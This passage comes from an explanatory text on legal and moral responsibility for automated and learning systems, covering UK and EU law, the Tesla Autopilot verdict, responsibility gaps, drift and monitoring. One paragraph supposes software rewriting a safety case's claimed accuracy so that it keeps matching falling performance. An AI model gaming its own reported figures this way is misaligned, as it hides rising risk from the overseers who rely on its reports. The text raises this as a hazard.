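If the car swerves towards a motorcyclist a moment before she takes the wheel, and even a careful driver could not then have avoided him, she is protected. If she ignores the demand and the car makes a safe stop that blocks a lane, she may be held responsible for the obstruction as if she had been driving.

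These rules address the complaint about liability sinks. A car that gave up control less than a second before impact, as Tesla's Autopilot did in many collisions, would break the rule about transition time. But the protection doesn't cover a user-in-charge who is drunk, and the Act creates a new offence of using an automated car when its dangerous condition would have been obvious to a careful user. Thick salt on the lens might count, but a software fault would not.

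To rely on the protection, the driver has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the 30 seconds had not run out. If they had run out and she blames the car's response, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. One second could therefore change who has to prove what, and the car's log is the obvious way to establish the timing. The Act allows regulations that require companies to share such data. It mentions sharing with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but not with the driver, who may need the data most.

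Protecting her doesn't make the company guilty of careless driving in her place, but the minister can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation after a traffic infraction. Compensation comes under an earlier law that is already in force, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

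Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. The minister can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the government was consulting on a draft until 9 September 2026. The official *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the year for implementing the Act.

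A few parts took effect earlier. Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software. A permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use it. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars, which the British company Wayve supplies to Uber, have ordinary private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. That driver has no protection as a user-in-charge and is legally much closer to the safety driver at Tempe.

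### Assigning duties along a supply chain

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for a high-risk AI system on its "provider", including risk management, testing and documentation. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, sets out who becomes the provider when a system passes through several hands. Suppose a developer sells the diabetes predictor in the EU as a medical device that counts as high-risk:

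| What happens next | Who is the provider |
|---|---|
| A distributor sells the predictor under its own brand | The distributor, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently |
| A chain of clinics makes a substantial modification to it | The chain of clinics |

The same article covers two other situations. If a clinic adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rate patients' risk of a heart attack, and this new purpose makes the chatbot high-risk, the clinic becomes its provider. If a manufacturer sells an insulin pump under its own name, and the pump contains a high-risk AI safety component, the manufacturer is the provider of that component.

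The original provider loses its status when someone else takes over in one of the ways in the table, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The predictor's developer would therefore have to tell the chain of clinics about the shortage of data on patients with high deprivation. A York role diagram could show that the clinics need this information, and Article 25 gives the developer a legal duty to provide it.

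A company is exempt from this duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's maker had done so, the clinic would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the documents it needs to fulfil them. That role would be unfair by Porter and colleagues' criteria, because the clinic couldn't carry it out with the support available. However, the clinic would have chosen to ignore the restriction, and in practice the exemption discourages it from using the chatbot this way.

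Suppliers of components, tools and services must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This resembles a carmaker's development interface agreement, but the AI Act makes it a legal requirement. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Testing the untested programming libraries in the earlier guideword example is therefore a task for the provider, because their authors may have no obligation to help it.

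CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. The criticism is fair if the roles are meant to describe who influences a system. But the roles also give a regulator a specific company to approach, which a detailed map of fifty contributors would not.

The current wording comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that also postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars, ships and aircraft come under separate EU safety laws, so Article 25 doesn't apply to them directly.

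### Liability without fault

The AI Act is mainly enforced by regulators, and a patient or pedestrian who wants compensation needs a different law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless.

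The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants can sue the manufacturer of the whole product or the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into it. They can also sue a company that substantially modified the product outside the manufacturer's control and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the product's importer. The directive excludes open-source software that volunteers supply outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable if the software makes the product defective.

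It also makes proof easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Courts judge a product by the safety people are entitled to expect. If a carmaker and its supplier have agreed that a detector can miss one pedestrian in a thousand, their agreement doesn't bind the pedestrian.

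Suppose a manufacturer sold the toy car with a late detector and disabled braking, each from a different supplier, and the inattentive driver hit a pedestrian, who lost €120,000. The Shapley value would assign €80,000 to the driver and €20,000 to each supplier, but under the directive the pedestrian can claim all €120,000 from the manufacturer, and the driver's carelessness doesn't reduce the claim. The manufacturer can then try to recover money from the driver and suppliers under national law. If the driver has no money or insurance, the manufacturer bears the driver's part.

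The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that each machine fault made the other irrelevant, because it is liable for the whole car. A supplier sued separately could still make that argument.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, for example against a hospital that used AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. An injured patient in the EU will therefore get help with proof when suing the software company, but will have to rely on national rules when suing a careless clinic. That could weaken the incentive to sue the doctor, who Lawton and colleagues found is the easier target in English law. It won't change the position in England, where new EU directives don't apply.

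### Dividing fault after a crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

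McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. They also sued Tesla, and the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in 2025. They argued that the car was defective in three ways:

- Autopilot worked on a road it wasn't suited to.
- It checked the driver's attention through his hands on the wheel and not with a camera.
- Automatic emergency braking didn't respond to obstacles outside the car's lane.

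The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had given inadequate warnings. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he had admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. It added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

In a structural causal model of the crash, Tesla's argument treats McGee's inattention as independent of the car's design. On that assumption, blocking Autopilot on this road would have changed nothing, because he would still have been looking for his phone. The plaintiffs needed a model in which the design affected his attention, either because he looked down only when he trusted Autopilot or because a camera would have made him look up. Their argument about braking didn't need this link, but it did require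 that braking could have prevented or reduced the harm at that speed with his foot on the accelerator. We can derive what follows from each model mathematically, but the jury had to decide which model was closer to the truth.

The parties also disputed Tesla's handling of the car's data. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said in a podcast interview that a forensic specialist had recovered data that Tesla had not handed over. She said the data showed that the car had detected the end of the road several seconds ahead, and also the parked vehicle, but never alerted the driver. Tesla denies a cover-up and notes in its motion that the judge had rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. There would have been much less to dispute if several parties had held copies of the car's log, as in Audita.

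On 1 August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, which Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) breaks down as $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. Other rules would have divided the same loss differently (leaving aside McGee's settlement):

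| Rule | Tesla | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's shares of fault | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |
| Shapley value, if the crash needed both the defect and the inattention | $64.5 million | $64.5 million |
| Joint and several liability | Up to the full $129 million, with a right to recover $86.4 million from McGee | $86.4 million, if he can pay it |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the whole loss, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they aren't a share of the loss, and none of the formal models would produce them.

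Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages.

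Business groups also support the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for offering one safety feature without several others, and that companies will respond by offering fewer. It also notes that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane could stop for hazards that aren't there and might then be hit from behind. This is a serious objection to the claim about braking, but it has less force against a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, because a false alarm there is mostly an annoyance. The jury assigned Tesla a single 33% share of responsibility, so engineers can't tell from the verdict which feature to change.

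### When the AI "did it"

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Tesla blamed a human driver, but under this law a company whose AI system acts with no human in control cannot defend itself by blaming the system.

Under AB 316, an AI system can be a cause of harm, but a company can't use that fact to shift part of the blame to the system. Porter and colleagues reach a similar result by assigning AI systems tasks but no liability.

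The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls AB 316 a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but its power is limited because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the toy car's crash happened in California, the detector's supplier couldn't defend itself by saying that the detector made its own decision. It could still argue that a timely warning would have made no difference because someone else had disabled the braking, or that the driver should have been looking. A developer who could not have foreseen the harm might also escape a negligence claim. The law can therefore still leave a responsibility gap.

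### Proof and the ability to pay

Formal models and courts use some similar concepts. Role diagrams and Audita's register record duties, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a party expected, which is close to foreseeability. Models and courts differ more in how they treat uncertainty. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant's fault or a product defect more likely than not caused the injury. Meeting that standard allows full recovery, but a claimant who falls just short gets nothing.

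Suppose a camera defect raises the number of accidents in a fleet from 20 to 30, each costing €100,000, and nobody can tell which 10 are the extra ones. The chance that the defect caused any particular accident is about 33%, so every claimant loses and the company pays nothing for €1 million of harm. If the defect had raised the number to 50, the chance would be 60%, so every claimant could win and the company would pay €5 million for €3 million of harm.

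Under a calculation like Chockler and Halpern's, the company would pay a third of each loss in the 30-accident case, or exactly €1 million in total. This gives the company a better incentive, but the 10 people it injured would each get only a third of their losses, and the company would also pay 20 others for accidents it didn't cause. The New York court in the DES cases accepted a similar compromise when it made drug companies pay according to market share.

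None of the formal definitions of causation includes wealth, and none should, because a driver's bank balance has no effect on whether he caused a crash. But it can greatly affect how much the victim collects. If McGee had not settled and could have paid only $1 million of his $86.4 million share, Florida's rule would have left the victims $85.4 million short. Joint and several liability would have required Tesla to cover that shortfall. Britain's requirement that a self-driving entity be financially sound addresses the same problem before any accident. Calculated shares are therefore safest to use after the victim has been paid, to divide the loss among the companies and their insurers.

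## Components that learn or change after deployment

The Florida jury judged one car as it was on one day in 2019. Many suppliers now change their software every few weeks, so the version involved in an accident may not be the one that assessors examined. Components that learn while in use raise a harder problem because they can develop behaviour that nobody has tested.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that nobody is responsible for such behaviour. His argument has four steps:

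1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by stating how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that goes on learning after delivery develops behaviour that no manual describes and that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict.
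4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for that behaviour, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

For a candle, for example, common knowledge of how candles behave serves as the manual. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects candles to do that.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose later routes. The rover falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it gained after landing.

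A more ordinary example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but can't predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable however good the programmer is.

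Matthias also thinks society can't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs. Society therefore has to find a new way to deal with the gap.

### Did anyone have control?

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it didn't properly advertise their dangers. He calls this a different point, but many critics treat it as the main one. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, summarise their objection that whoever deployed the system chose to use a machine that was predictably unpredictable. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) discuss the comparison with a drunk driver, who may have had no control when he crashed but did when he decided to drink. In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms, Porter likewise traces responsibility, in the sense of attributability, to the people who delegated the task to the machine.

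A common reply is that refusing to use unpredictable systems would mean losing their benefits, including the lives they save if they make fewer mistakes than people. Those benefits are a good reason to release such a system, but they don't show that nobody is responsible for releasing it. The operator who ran her cargo ship aground to avoid a ferry also had a good reason, and she still had to explain what she did.

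The comparison with the drunk driver is limited, because driving drunk is wrong even if nothing happens, whereas releasing a well-tested lift isn't. Tracing an accident back to the release may therefore identify someone who has to answer for it but doesn't deserve blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) adds that in a hospital, tracing may lead to whole committees of experts.

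Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an account, even if he can only say that he did his best. If software drives the lorry, the software's engineers, testers and compliance officers may all owe the parents an account.

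On this account, someone is answerable where Matthias finds a responsibility gap, though the parents may still have nobody to blame. The account also depends on who had an obligation at the time of the accident. A developer whose work ended on delivery may have had no obligation to guard against what the lorry learned a year later, unless a contract or law created one.

### Did anyone know enough?

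Matthias rejects statistics as a substitute for knowledge. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he says, this doesn't guarantee against errors. He is right that statistics can't rule out any single error, but a supplier can know its product's error rate and control whether anyone keeps measuring it after release. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, accept that responsibility requires control and knowledge but add that negligent ignorance is no excuse. A supplier that never checks how its product performs in use is therefore in a weak position to plead ignorance.

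Vallor and Vierkant raise a different objection to the argument. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness and unconscious stereotypes influence people's decisions, and that people often invent reasons for what they did. If imperfect knowledge and control were enough to create a responsibility gap, there would be gaps for much of what people do. Vallor and Vierkant think holding people responsible is still justified because it makes them better at acting responsibly.

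This works only if those people are vulnerable to the feelings and demands of the people they harm, but the staff behind an AI system may be too far from the victims to be affected much. An engineer who approves an update for 500 hospitals will probably never meet a patient it injures. Vallor and Vierkant's proposal therefore mostly moves the gap to the staff instead of closing it.

### Is a gap a bad thing?

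Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents Tigard's reasoning as a choice between two cases. If responsibility traces back to humans, there is no gap. If it doesn't, and machines can't properly be blamed, then nobody can be, and it is a mistake to demand someone to blame.

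"Responsibility gap" here means a case in which nobody is a proper target, so Tigard is in effect arguing that such a case isn't a defect. Matthias partly agrees. He says that when a technician loses an ordinary remote-controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He thinks learning machines are a bigger problem because they will create more and more such cases. He doesn't mention that a company can choose whether its machine keeps learning, whereas nobody chooses to have a sandstorm.

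Mainz and colleagues argue that some responsibility gaps are welcome. They imagine a government that can use either human officials or an equally accurate AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both will wrongly refuse some people, but when an official does so, somebody is also responsible for wrongdoing, which can bring guilt and punishment.

Mainz and colleagues think this responsibility is bad in itself. Suppose your daughter and another woman are injured in a fight, and nobody will ever find out which of them attacked and which defended herself. You would still hope that your daughter wasn't the attacker. Danaher welcomes some gaps for a different reason, that machines can relieve people of tragic choices in which every option does some wrong.

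Mainz and colleagues claim only that avoiding responsibility for wrongdoing is one reason in favour of automation, which other reasons may outweigh. They also assume in their example that the AI system is as accurate as the officials. A real system might be that accurate at first, but the government would know whether it was still accurate a few years later only if somebody had the job of checking. The argument therefore can't justify having nobody look for new errors, even if it justifies having nobody to blame for past ones.

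### Four kinds of change

Burton and colleagues propose a way to give developers more control and knowledge before release. Engineers, lawyers and people who know the setting would discuss borderline situations, such as whether a self-driving car may break the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They would adjust their judgements, their principles and the system's intended functions until all three were consistent with each other. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle who is responsible for outcomes that result from events after the design is finished.

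Those events include four kinds of change, which can all be illustrated with the fleet of 40 driverless taxis:

- **A supplier's update.** The detector's supplier installs a new version overnight.
- **An operator's new settings or use.** The taxi company raises the top speed from 50 to 60 km/h.
- **Drift in the surroundings.** Electric scooters become popular, and the detector has seen few of them.
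- **Learning in service.** The planner adjusts its braking in response to passengers' ratings. Passengers dislike sudden stops, so it gradually learns to brake later.

| Change | What becomes false | Who can notice | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's update | Safety-case evidence, because the tests were on the old version; perhaps the causal equation | The supplier, and the operator if told | The supplier; the operator if it can refuse the update |
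| New settings or use | The contract's assumption about speed; the role diagram, because the operator has made a design decision | The operator; the supplier only if it receives the data | The operator |
| Drift | The contract's assumption that conditions resemble the tests | The operator on the spot, or a supplier that compares many customers | The operator can restrict use; the supplier can retrain |
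| Learning in service | The causal equation and the evidence; the role diagram, because passengers now help to train the planner | Perhaps nobody, unless somebody compares the planner with its earlier self | Whoever can switch off the learning |

Drift and learning affect a structural causal model differently. Drift, such as an increase in scooters, makes one of the faults more common but doesn't change the equation that determines which faults lead to a crash. An investigator can still use the equation to find the causes of a crash, but any degree of blame calculated from the old probabilities will be wrong. If the planner has learned to brake later, the equation has changed, and the investigator needs the one for the version of the planner that was running at the time of the crash.

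What counts as a correct answer can also change. Burton and colleagues discuss a system that advises doctors on sepsis. It uses 48 measurements to place each patient in one of 750 states and recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors have gradually been moving from fluids towards these drugs, so a system trained on older practice can become outdated even if the patient population doesn't change.

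*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing the idea of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Distinguishing knowledge from control is particularly useful after a system is released, because the party that knows about a change often can't do anything about it.

### A hospital and its supplier

Suppose a hospital uses a program like the diabetes predictor. Among patients who will have a serious complication within six months, the program rates 90% of those from better-off areas as high risk, but only 70% of those from deprived areas. If one patient in ten comes from a deprived area and both groups have complications equally often, the program finds 88% of cases overall.

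In March, a clinic in a deprived area closes and its patients move to the hospital, which raises the share of hospital patients from deprived areas to four in ten. In June, the supplier installs a retrained version that finds 94% of cases among patients from better-off areas and 60% among those from deprived areas. The supplier tested it on a group that resembled the hospital's patients before the clinic closed.

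| Cases found out of 1,000 | Old mix of patients | New mix of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 880 | 820 |
| Retrained version | 906 | 804 |

The supplier's tests showed an improvement from 88% to 90.6%, but the hospital's actual rate fell to 80.4%. The retrained version is better only when fewer than about 29% of patients come from deprived areas. Anyone who knew both the hospital's patient mix and the new version's performance in each group could easily have predicted the fall, but the hospital had only the first and the supplier only the second.

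Suppose their contract guaranteed a rate of 85% as long as no more than 20% of patients came from deprived areas. Both versions would meet this guarantee, so the supplier hasn't breached it. The assumption about patients has failed, but the hospital couldn't have stopped people from needing treatment. It could have monitored the mix of patients and told the supplier when it changed, but the contract didn't give anyone that duty.

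The program now misses 196 cases in 1,000 instead of 120, an increase of 76. The update would have prevented 26 misses with the old patients, but it added 16 with the new ones. A Shapley calculation averages these two effects, which gives the update a share of −5 and the change in patients a share of 81. This result is strange because the supplier would receive credit for helping patients the hospital no longer had in June. To judge the supplier's decision to release the update, an investigator should use the patients the hospital had at the time, for whom the update caused 16 more misses.

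*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025) describes a proposal that key stakeholders should take joint responsibility for such gaps. This would at least give patients someone to ask. But if the hospital and the supplier jointly promise to keep the program safe, each may expect the other to check the mix of patients, which is how no one ended up with the duty in the flood plan for Carlisle. They therefore have to divide the promise into tasks.

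### Limits, versions and living safety cases

The most obvious check is to count the complications the program misses, but this is slow. Suppose the hospital has 20 complications a month among these patients. Over six months it would expect about 14 misses at the old rate and 24 at the new one. An alarm set at 21 or more misses would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the real change. Each prediction covers six months, so the hospital would have to wait another six months for the last results. By then a year would have passed, with about 18 extra misses.

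Treatment also distorts the count. Suppose the old version originally found 88 of every 100 patients heading for a complication. If treatment prevents half of the complications in those 88 patients, 44 still occur, along with 12 among the patients the program missed. The program then seems to have found only 44 of 56, or 79%, although it works as well as before. The hospital should therefore compare this figure with its own earlier figures, not with the supplier's tests. If the supplier retrains the program on these records without correcting for treatment, the new version may learn that the 44 patients whose complications were prevented were never at risk.

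A limit on the program's inputs works much faster because the hospital knows where patients live as soon as they register. It could have noticed in March that the share from deprived areas had passed 20%. The limit needs a named owner with the authority to act, perhaps the hospital's Clinical Safety Officer. The owner also needs instructions, such as to tell the supplier within a week and to have doctors ignore "low risk" ratings for these patients until new tests are complete.

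Engineers can sometimes build the response into the machine. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. The hospital's fallback is its doctors' own judgement, so the doctors must stay in practice.

If the hospital keeps old versions, investigators can re-run a decision on the version that made it, and the hospital can restore an earlier version if an update makes things worse. Restoring an earlier version doesn't reverse a change in the patients. In this example, it would have raised the rate from 80.4% to 82%, which is still below 85%.

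Burton and colleagues suggest using machine learning on operating data to check whether the original safety case was accurate. Researchers have tried this on treatment of an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery. Burton and colleagues hope it will eventually let developers update safety cases continuously, although they expect this to work better for technical claims than for claims about responsibility or liability. Ryan and colleagues say teams can also revise their role analysis while a system is in use.

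If a safety case claims a rate of 85% and the measured rate falls to 80%, the easiest way to make the safety case true again is to change the number. Software could do this automatically, so that the document always matched the data even as the risk increased. A person with the authority to accept the extra risk should therefore have to approve and sign any weaker claim.

### Changes approved in advance

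Medical regulators traditionally approve a particular version of a device, and a manufacturer that changes it significantly has to apply again. This discourages manufacturers from retraining a program even when its accuracy is falling. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 for devices that use AI, the process works like this:

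1. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, such as retraining on recent patients twice a year. It states whether the change will be automatic and whether every user will receive the same version.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol covering the data, the retraining method, the tests that the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.
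4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. If a new version passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application, and it keeps a record of the change.
6. If the version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If it wants to make a change that the plan doesn't cover, the ordinary rules apply, and it may need a new approval.

The quality of the plan depends on its tests. If the plan had required only an average of 85% on the supplier's usual test patients, the retrained version would have passed with 90.6%. If the plan had also required at least 70% in each group, that version would have failed, because it found only 60% of cases among patients from deprived areas.

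The law also limits how much a device can change through many small steps. Many American devices are cleared because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the device already on the market has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

A plan permits the manufacturer to make changes but doesn't by itself oblige it to. If the patient population changes and the manufacturer does nothing, it may still be complying fully with its plan.

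### Modifications and updates in European law

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count. The provider of such a system must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, as could happen when treatment changes the records used for training.

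These definitions concern changes to the AI system. When the clinic closed in March, the program's accuracy fell by six percentage points, but no new assessment would have been necessary because nobody had modified the program. Other parts of the Act deal with drift. Providers must monitor their high-risk systems after release, and organisations that use them must follow the monitoring instructions and report risks to the provider. Whether anyone would have noticed the drop in March therefore depends largely on whether the provider's instructions mentioned the mix of patients.

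Product liability law used to favour manufacturers of products that change. Burton and colleagues explain that under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after it supplied the product. They expect it to be extremely difficult to prove that a learning system was defective when it left the manufacturer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive limits this defence. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect comes from something within its control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control in this sense if it can supply updates itself. The directive therefore covers some cases of drift. If the hospital's supplier could have released a safer version for the new patients and didn't, an injured patient might have a claim even though the program hadn't changed. If the supplier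 released that version and the hospital never installed it, the failure would normally be outside the supplier's control.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to continue learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This comes close to answering Matthias directly, but only on compensation. Strict liability does not require the manufacturer to have predicted the harm, so a court can order it to pay compensation without deciding whether it deserves blame.

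Burton and colleagues would put some of the liability on the organisation that uses the machine. A hospital is liable for a nurse's negligence, but if it replaces the nurse with a machine that makes the same mistake, it may owe nothing, because a machine can't commit a legal wrong. They propose treating the machine as a person solely to make the organisation liable. The comparison with employees is especially apt for machines that learn in service, because employees also learn on the job, sometimes badly, and their employers are liable for the resulting harm even when they couldn't have predicted it.

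### Evidence from systems in use

Hospitals have already experienced drift. Wong and colleagues (2021) studied 24 American hospitals and found that daily alerts from a widely used sepsis program rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the program off in April 2020. The extra alerts made the problem obvious to staff, but it would have been harder to notice if the program had started issuing too few.

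In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri and colleagues examined records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found harmful data shifts linked to patients' demographics, the type of hospital, where patients were admitted from and changes in laboratory tests. When their monitoring software detected drift during the pandemic, retraining the model improved its predictions. This is encouraging evidence for monitoring, but the study used old records, so the researchers had time to clean the data and no patients were waiting for the results.

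Many hospitals don't make basic checks on the predictive models they use. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of American hospitals reported using such models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. The hospital in the example would have needed to make both checks and repeat them after March.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and these early recalls probably reflect faults present from the start more often than drift. Babic and colleagues (2025) concluded that the FDA's database of adverse events isn't adequate for assessing the safety of AI devices. The reporting system is designed for malfunctions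 that happen at an identifiable moment, whereas a drifting program makes somewhat more mistakes than before.

Driverless taxis leave better records, and their recalls show how much detection can vary:

| Recall | Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2025, 1,212 vehicles | Collisions with gates and chains | Waymo knew of collisions, and federal regulators had opened an investigation |
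| Waymo, December 2025, about 3,000 vehicles | Passing stopped school buses | A school district in Austin, Texas, reported repeated violations |
| Zoox, December 2025, 332 vehicles | Crossing the centre line near junctions | Zoox noticed one case and found 62 in its records |

Waymo had installed the software that dealt with the gates months before it announced the May recall. In the school bus case, the Austin district reported further violations after Waymo updated the software to prevent them. An update is therefore weak evidence that a company has solved a problem until someone has checked the new version on the road, and here the people best placed to check were outside the company.

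None of these figures measures the rate at which AI systems drift. Recall figures include only problems somebody found and reported, so a company that monitors its products carefully may have more recalls than one that doesn't.

### What better procedure can't remove

Better procedure could have prevented most of the harm in the hospital example without anyone having to understand the inside of a neural network. The supplier could have published results for each group, the hospital could have monitored its patients, and the contract could have specified who had to tell whom.

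A component that learns in service is harder to control because it can change faster than anyone can test it. Suppose a taxi's detector encounters 200 pedestrians a day and learns from them every night. Showing that it finds 99.9% of pedestrians takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 15 days. By then, the company would have used 15 versions, each tested on only 200 encounters.

The company can avoid this by letting a copy of the detector learn in the background and releasing it only after testing. Learning in service then becomes an ordinary update, with someone responsible for approving it. This is a third option besides giving up learning machines or accepting the gap, which Matthias wrote about as if they were the only two. However, it delays adaptation, so a lift that waits two weeks to adapt would be too late for a one-week conference. The delay is worth accepting for a pedestrian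 detector but probably not for a lift, where the worst likely result of adapting without it is a missed meeting.

Small groups remain a problem even if the component never changes. If the hospital had only two complications a year among patients with a rare condition, it could take decades to find out whether the program had become worse for them. Monitoring inputs also can't detect a change that nobody thought to measure. The hospital could track its patients' addresses and ages and still miss a new drug that alters the meaning of a blood test.

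Monitoring also requires people who can recognise a wrong answer. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. If its accuracy declined, the local staff would have little chance of noticing, because they can't make the diagnosis themselves. The supplier could arrange for a distant pathologist to check a sample of the images each month, but between checks, patients would still depend on a program that nobody nearby could judge.
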